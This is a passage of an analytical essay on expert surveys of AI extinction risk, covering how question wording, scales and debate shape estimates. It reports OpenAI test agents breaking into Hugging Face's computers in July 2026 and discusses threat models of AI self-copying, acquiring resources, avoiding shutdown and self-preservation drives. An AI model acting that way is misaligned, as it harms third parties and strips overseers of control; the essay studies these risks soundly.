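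The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed both the scale and the examples, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a risk less serious when it is given as a percentage than as a number of people, such as 1 in 20. Someone who wants to express the same mild worry on both scales would therefore choose a smaller probability when using odds. This alone seems unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold difference, so the examples probably account for much of it. In a comment on FRI's announcement of the tournament, one reader suggested testing the two changes separately. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, and another would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five.

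The ranking of the dangers may be more stable than the estimates of how likely they are. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Respondents greatly changed their estimates of how likely extinction was, but hardly changed how much of the danger they attributed to AI. This is only a rough comparison of medians, and FRI's published figures for the second survey do not compare AI with nuclear weapons. Still, it suggests that a survey might be useful for comparing two dangers even if it cannot measure either one.

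Nobody seems to have published the same experiment with AI experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee wrote beneath the announcement that both groups were probably less susceptible, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect on experts could be hundreds of times smaller and still change their estimates enormously. In September 2023 Morris, writing with FRI, said the tournament had left many questions open and that FRI hoped to study better ways to elicit small probabilities, among other subjects.

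Superforecasters in the tournament did not treat 1% as the smallest possible answer, since their medians included 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens. Other respondents may get less help with small numbers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether machines could have experiences, explained in its instructions what 0%, 50% and 100% meant but gave no example of a small probability.

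Rounding tiny probabilities up to 1% cannot explain AI Impacts' results, however. About a quarter of its 2024 respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 1% or less. If all of them meant one in a million, the mean of 18.3% would fall by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and the median would still be 10%. A new scale would lower these figures substantially only if it led people who now answer 10% or 25% to give far smaller numbers. Grace and colleagues think some such effect is possible but that experts' training may limit it. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities. That is weak evidence, because people who fear AI have more reason to think about it.

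### Why Thomas Dietterich declined to answer

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher believes, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk and of policies to reduce it, and he doubted that respondents, who did not have to justify their numbers, had done one.

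Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what the systems could do or when they would exist. He considers such vague scenarios dangerous because they distract people from more urgent problems.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She did not think this question should displace other subjects, since different concerns together give more reason to be careful. She also addressed her own bias, pointing out that she had written at length about arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

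Dietterich is right that the question about five long-run effects assumes HLMI will exist, but that assumption does not explain the high figures. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment assume nothing about HLMI, so someone who thinks nobody will ever build it could answer 0%. Yet the average answers to these questions were higher. Van Erven's complaint is harder to assess. The version of the question that came closest to naming a mechanism, human inability to control AI, got the highest answers, but even that version was far from the detailed account he wanted.

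Dietterich's broader objection may still be correct. A researcher who had never taken extinction seriously might infer from being asked about it several times that its probability is above 0%. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents only about extinction from AI and others about AI in a list with asteroids, nuclear war and disease.

Loaded questions could also drive sceptics away. Grace and colleagues record that 492 people opened the 2023 survey without answering anything. If all of them left because of the questions and would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, counting them would lower the share who put it at 10% or more from 38% to about 32%, a noticeable but not large change. This estimate leaves out people who never opened the survey because they knew what earlier ones had been like.

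### A predicted vote that became a probability

Organisers can also lose the exact wording of a question when they write up the answers. FRI's expert panel, LEAP, considered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant but does not transform society. FRI asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each scenario was closest to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. FRI at first reported these figures as the chances that experts gave to rapid and slow progress.

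Readers pointed out two mistakes in FRI's report. FRI had treated the scenario judged closest of three as one that would come true, and had treated a share of votes as a probability. An expert who is sure that 23 of every 100 panelists will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23%, even if she thinks it has almost no chance of winning the vote. By November 2025 FRI had corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the predicted share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario.

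FRI's question has the advantage that forecasts can be scored against the panel's vote in 2030, whereas nobody could say objectively whether progress had been "rapid". But a careless reader could also mistake the NLP survey's 36% for the chance of a catastrophe.

### Drafting a question about AI and nuclear weapons

To compare the dangers of AI and a weapon fairly, a survey would have to ask the same people about both, using the same number of deaths and the same deadline. It should ask for a probability and not tell respondents to assume that any particular kind of AI will exist. It would also need a separate category for disasters that involve both AI and nuclear weapons.

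The number of deaths needs some thought. A threshold of 100 million is well above the toll of COVID-19, but in the 2022 modelling the explosions alone kill more people than that in a war between the United States and Russia. Respondents would therefore not have to decide whether the famine models are right. A question with these features might read:

> How likely is each of the following events before the end of 2050? Answer from 0% to 100%, using as many decimal places as you need. In each event, at least 100 million people die within five years. Include deaths from any hunger or disease that follows.
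>
> A. A nuclear war causes the deaths, and it would have happened without AI.
>
> B. A nuclear war causes the deaths, and it would not have happened without AI.
>
> C. Something other than a nuclear war causes the deaths, and it would not have happened without AI.

The order of the events should vary at random. Half of the respondents should answer in odds instead of percentages, and neither group should see examples. If both groups rank the events in the same order, the ranking is worth reporting even if their probabilities differ widely. A follow-up question could split C into misuse and loss of control.

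Suppose a respondent answers 3% for A, 2% for B and 2% for C. If B counts towards both dangers, her figures are about 5% for nuclear war and 4% for AI. If B counts only towards AI, they are 3% and 4%, so AI ranks higher. Readers could see that the order depends on B and decide how to count it.

The draft would still need trial interviews, like those the NLP team held before its survey. Respondents might disagree, for instance, about whether a nuclear war over Taiwan's chip factories would have happened without AI.

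## Why do experts disagree, and why does debate not settle it?

Experts can disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In 2023 FRI had 22 people with opposing views on AI discuss their views for two months and estimate the chance that AI would destroy humanity by 2100. At the end, the worried half's median estimate was 20%, still more than 160 times the sceptical half's 0.12%. People usually attribute such gaps to which experts are asked, how much those experts have read, what they imagine AI will be like, or what they stand to gain.

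### Safety leaders and security officials

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, who were mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety. A few months later, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed American national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired generals (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

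| | AI safety leaders | National security practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 59 | 111 |
| Outcome they judged | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | AI causes at least 10 million deaths |
| Deadline | 2100 | 2050 |
| Result | Median of 25% | 40% gave at least a 5% chance |
| Median date for AGI | 2033 | 2032 |

The safety leaders look far more worried, but we can't tell from the figures by how much, because their estimates include AI disempowering humanity, which could happen without any deaths, and their deadline was fifty years later. One leader put extinction below 10% and disempowerment well above that. Still, the lowest answer among the 59 leaders was 5%, for an outcome much worse than 10 million deaths.

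The two groups expect AGI at almost the same time, so different timelines cannot explain much of the gap between them. Among the safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. Timelines therefore account for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates (the square of the correlation).

A third of the security practitioners also expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Read literally, this is close to permanent disempowerment, and people who expect something presumably think it more likely than not. On that reading, a third of the practitioners were more pessimistic than the typical safety leader. More probably, they imagined a particular system that nobody could shut down, such as a computer worm that keeps spreading, and not the end of human power. (At the launch of the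 survey, one of the Institute's directors called respondents "very confident" that AI would escape control within ten years, although only a third expected it.)

People's work seems to affect which dangers they notice. Among the practitioners, who spend their careers watching adversaries, 72% placed misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to national security. On biological weapons, 33% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk, and another 37% said it would within two or three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the Institute's audience that she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. Some practitioners shared these doubts, writing that producing and spreading a pathogen remains the hard part, whatever AI can design.

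A lower estimate also does not always mean less concern about policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. Only 40% put that risk at 5% or more, so some of the 61% evidently consider a risk below 5% too high.

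The choice of whom to survey therefore explains part of the variation between surveys, but it cannot explain why people within one profession disagree so much. For example, AI Impacts' respondents had all published at leading AI venues, yet their 2024 estimates varied widely.

### Does reading about the danger make people worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined whether sceptics have simply not read the arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety.

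One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Hinton's fear that a capable system would come to treat people as obstacles depends on this idea.

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true share may be much higher, because the remaining 63% includes both experts who had never heard of it and those who had only heard of it.

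People who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to worry less. Those less familiar with instrumental convergence were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Only 15% of those who knew this term agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

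Some of that gap comes from the safety researchers in the sample. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven of them rated the statements. Their average on this statement is so low that none of the seven can have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. The link therefore probably exists outside the safety profession too, but the numbers are small.

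A link between knowing about AI safety concepts and worrying about AI does not show that the knowledge causes the worry. People who can name many homeopathic remedies probably trust homeopathy more than average, but learning the names would not make others trust it. Likewise, researchers who already fear AI have a reason to read about its dangers, while those who think AGI is impossible have little reason to. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the term for this idea.

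A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument and say that worry comes from ignorance of machine learning. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about technical subjects such as Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model.

Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. The test was weak because each text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past this stage, too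 few to detect anything but a large effect.

The sceptics in FRI's study received a long series of essays on the danger, questioned specialists about it and typically spent 80 hours on the project. Their median estimate of the risk rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. This is much better evidence than Field's correlations, and it suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main reason such people are sceptical.

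### Tools, agents and the off switch

Field also proposes that experts disagree because they picture AI in two different ways. Respondents who expected future systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would try to protect itself. Respondents who wanted AGI soon agreed more that people could always switch AI off, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

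The two camps overlap. Of all respondents, 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have believed both. These views are compatible, because a danger can be serious even if people exaggerate it.

The averages for each occupation, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), also suggest that the pictures differ on an unexpected point.

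| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups nearly agreed about whether AI would try to preserve itself but differed much more about whether people could turn it off. There were so few safety researchers that this is only weak evidence, but it fits the public debate, where LeCun also disputes the loss of control rather than the goals.

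The two pictures may explain little of the disagreement. Someone who believes that AI will have goals and that nobody can switch it off has already accepted most of the case for worry, so the picture may only restate the conclusion. The respondents' written comments are more helpful. One objected that today's language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. These two respondents might agree about present systems and disagree only about future ones.

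### Donors, companies and careers

People on each side also suspect the other of having a stake in its conclusions. Donors worried about AI have paid for much of the research. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both close to the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy also funded FRI's paired study, and Open Philanthropy staff recommended some of the worried participants. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey of security practitioners.

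Katja Grace of AI Impacts has conceded that the complaint about effective altruism is "probably hard to head off", but she says that her colleagues' beliefs about AI vary more than people think. A stronger defence is that some donor-funded studies have produced results that were not alarming. With funding from Open Philanthropy, FRI published a sceptical estimate of 0.12% and reported that the worried side had failed to change it. A survey supported by the Future of Life Institute found that most security practitioners put the risk of a catastrophe below 5%. Donors have more influence over which questions researchers ask, though, and a survey about extinction will produce headlines about extinction almost regardless of the answers.

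A different suspicion concerns the companies. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade told the Associated Press that doomsday stories are tempting for the leading laboratories because they help "recruit certain types of folks", as the Los Angeles Times reports. That may well be true of some companies, though it cannot explain the worry outside them. In Field's survey, moreover, industry staff were the group most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, which is not what one would expect if employees were repeating an alarming company line. (Only about fourteen of them answered, and they did not necessarily work for the leading laboratories.)

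The industry figures would better fit the opposite charge, that people who build AI for a living have reasons to believe it is safe. Strict limits could put them out of work or reduce the value of their shares, and few people like to think that their work endangers everyone. But these motives cannot explain the most sceptical estimates, because nine of the eleven sceptics in FRI's study were superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting records and not for any work on AI. As a group, they gave far lower figures than AI researchers typically do.

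Safety researchers have careers to protect too, since one who decided that the danger was negligible might have to find other work. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) added that these researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, and that this belief is hard to give up. The reader thought superforecasters had much less to lose by admitting that the risk was 2 or 3%. This difference is a reason to examine the worried side's arguments carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong.

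### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

FRI designed its study partly to find out what disagreement remains after both sides have listened to each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the method adversarial collaboration, in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

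All eleven sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. From April to May 2023, pairs from opposite groups met on video calls every two weeks, and each person tried to summarize the other's position. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants also argued on an online forum and wrote down the reasons for their forecasts.

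The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. FRI did not include disempowerment without such a collapse, which was included in AI Impacts' question.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
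|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

Even the small shift in the worried group's estimates had little to do with the debate. Six people lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a question the groups had debated, which was how often other species have died out since humans appeared.

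The disagreement does not seem to have come mainly from misunderstanding. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group had written about itself. However, a reader of FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the worried group's argument that *survival* would require many things to go right.

This omission matters because the sceptics made the same argument in reverse, that *extinction* would require many things to go wrong. If extinction requires ten independent steps, each 80% likely, its probability is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. If survival requires ten such steps instead, the probability of survival is about 11% and that of extinction about 89%. Both calculations are correct, but people disagree about which description fits the world, and multiplying probabilities cannot settle that.

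### What would change their minds by 2030?

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. They and the staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. A crux is useful only if the event it concerns has a reasonable chance of happening and would matter if it did. The table gives medians for four of these cruxes.

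| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried | Estimate for 2100 if it happens: worried | Chance: sceptics | Estimate for 2100 if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their views | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
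| Superforecasters as a group change their views | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The evaluators' finding was the best crux for bringing the sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but only to 1%, and they thought it very unlikely. It would hardly surprise the worried participants, and its absence would reassure them only a little.

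Several popular topics of public debate were even less useful. Faster economic growth, compulsory government testing of models and the politicization of AI risk would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group.

Each group cared a good deal about whether people it trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume those people had learned something new, not because participants would simply follow them. This is a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but if everyone waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, a whole group can keep the same view for a long time.

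Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried participants gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, while the sceptics gave 2450. The worried group put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, a set so broad that the groups agree less than the figures suggest. The figures still show that many of the sceptics were not dismissing the danger, and one of them remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

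The two groups still disagree when the question includes disasters that some people would survive. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that an AI disaster kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 was 32%, while the sceptical group's was 1%.

The two groups gave different dates because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. They also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. One reader suggested that they had to rely on such arguments because they were predicting something unprecedented. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people selected for accurate forecasting counts against it.

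That answer has some force, but the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts badly underestimated AI progress, which weakens it. Expecting slow change usually serves forecasters well, but it misleads them when change is fast. The study also had only 22 participants, whom FRI chose because they disagreed, so it cannot show how often debate would fail among experts in general. The team later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

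### Can anyone justify a probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a simpler explanation, that the forecasters did not converge because they had almost no evidence to go on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask how a forecaster could justify such a probability to someone who doubts it.

Insurers estimate how likely a driver is to crash by looking at a reference class, a set of similar drivers whose accidents are on record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class, because we can't learn from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

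Scientists can use theory to calculate the risk from asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones should occur. They use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No tested theory allows a similar calculation for AI. Some researchers have assumed that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than the physics of asteroids. It also would not help anyone estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

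A forecaster with neither a reference class nor a theory can still ask people to trust her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success in predicting elections does not show skill in predicting something as different as an AI catastrophe. They also argue that ordinary scoring methods hardly penalize people who exaggerate very small risks. In their example, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, and forecaster G does too but never gives a probability below 1%. For an event with a one in a million chance, G's estimate is ten thousand times too high. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident of seeing that F is better under the logarithmic score, a common scoring method.

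Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on safety. Logarithmic scoring also encourages higher estimates. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure between several small numbers does better to choose a larger one.

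The example of F and G is a stronger argument against small estimates than against large ones. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own rough formula, telling F and G apart takes about 1 divided by the fourth power of G's minimum forecasts. That is 100 million forecasts if the minimum is 1%, but only about 600 if it is 20%. A track record cannot show whether a sceptic who says 0.1% should have said one in a million, but it would soon reveal a general habit of inflating tiny risks to 20%. The objection about reference classes remains, because a forecaster might exaggerate only about AI and be accurate on everything else.

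Much of this also applies to nuclear war. Physicists can calculate what a warhead would do to a city, but they have no theory of how often leaders will decide to use one, and leaders have done so in only one war. False alarms and near misses give forecasters somewhat more evidence than they have for AI. Even so, anyone who compares a percentage for AI with one for nuclear war is comparing judgments rather than measurements.

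Ezra Karger, who helped run both FRI studies, defends the numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that decision-makers already rely on unstated forecasts, and that FRI wanted to make these beliefs visible. A government that ignores AI risk, for example, in effect assumes the risk is small. Molly Hickman of the forecasting website Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating probabilities also makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test results or economic effects, but not for extinction.

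The most damaging reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came from a reader, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that restrictions would probably increase the risk, as they also claim. They answer that whoever wants to limit other people's freedom must first justify it, which is a respectable political principle but does not reduce the danger. For the same reason, they deliberately leave out any reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger.

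Another reader asked what the forecasts assume about precautions. If astronomers were certain to find and deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but they would still have to keep looking. Similarly, three of FRI's worried participants lowered their estimates of AI risk because they expected governments to act, so a politician who took the lower figures as a reason not to act would be misreading them.

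Real-world data will not easily replace these judgments. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that an estimate based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably put the risk of extinction very low, but would apply only to present technology. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence and recommends that policymakers also describe uncertainty in ways that do not require a probability. That would avoid false precision, but officials would still have to decide how much money and freedom to give up to guard against a danger of unknown size.

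### How one piece of evidence can widen the gap

New evidence may not bring people's estimates closer together even when they agree on what it means. Suppose something happens that is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. Each person can apply Bayes' rule, the usual rule for updating a belief, by converting their probability of catastrophe into odds, multiplying by three and converting back.

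| | Worried researcher | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Belief beforehand | 20% | 0.1% |
| The same belief as odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 999 |
| Odds after the evidence | 3 to 4 | 3 to 999 |
| Belief afterwards | 43% | 0.3% |

The sceptic and the worried researcher have both reasoned correctly, and they agree about how strong the evidence is. Yet the gap between their estimates has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 43. The sceptic would need six independent pieces of evidence this strong to reach 42%, roughly the worried researcher's estimate after one.

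A lack of disasters is even less informative. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% a decade and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. If the risk is the same every year, the first person gives a safe year a probability of about 98.95% and the sceptic gives it 99.99%, so a safe year is only about 1% more likely if the sceptic is right. An observer who began by thinking both equally likely to be right would still give the higher figure a 49.7% chance after one safe year, and 47% after a safe decade. It would take about 105 safe years to provide evidence as strong as the threefold evidence in the table, this time in the sceptic's favour.

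The risk from AI will probably change as the systems improve, so safe years are even weaker evidence of safety. Someone who expects the danger to begin with superintelligence will learn almost nothing from a safe year before it exists. This is why smaller incidents attract so much attention.

### The break-in at Hugging Face as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, a kind of event that people had previously discussed mostly in theory. Whether the break-in should change anyone's estimate of the danger from AI depends on how likely it would have been if advanced AI were going to remain controllable.

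LeCun sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. If he is right, badly contained hacking agents would sometimes escape whether or not later systems are controllable, so the break-in is almost as likely either way. A sceptic who considers it 1.2 times as likely if catastrophe lies ahead would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.12%. Amodei sees the same event as a warning. Someone who agrees with him might consider it three times as likely if catastrophe lies ahead, as in the example, and go from 20% to 43%. People who disagree about AI therefore also disagree about how strong the evidence is, which widens the gap between their estimates.

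FRI's participants had considered related events three years earlier. One question asked about cyberattacks by 2030, though its writers can hardly have had an AI company's own test agents in mind. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 21% whether or not the attacks occurred. The sceptical group's was 0.12% with the attacks and 0.10% without them.

The evaluators' finding, the best crux in the study, is a closer match to what has happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted one version of the criteria, which describes a system that "can infiltrate secured, private computing clusters". OpenAI's agents did break into another company's computers. But the crux also covered a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so the break-in resembles only part of what the sceptics said would raise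 their estimate to 1%.

The best-known experts have not publicly given figures for the same outcome from both before and after the incident, so their statements do not show whether it changed their estimates. Hinton gave his 10–20% figure in April 2025, and it is unclear from his later comparison with Three Mile Island whether his estimate of an AI takeover has changed. Hubinger gave his figure in September 2026, after the break-in, so it does not show whether he had changed his mind. Amodei cites the incident in arguing for slowing down, but people can change what they want done about a risk without changing their estimate of its size.

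The Institute for Security and Technology is unusually well placed to measure the effect of the Hugging Face break-in on expert opinion. Mauro reports that the Institute's survey closed on 15 July, just before news of the break-in. If the Institute put the same questions to the same 111 people again, it could see how far their answers had moved, but it would still have to separate the effect of the break-in from that of everything else that has happened in AI since.
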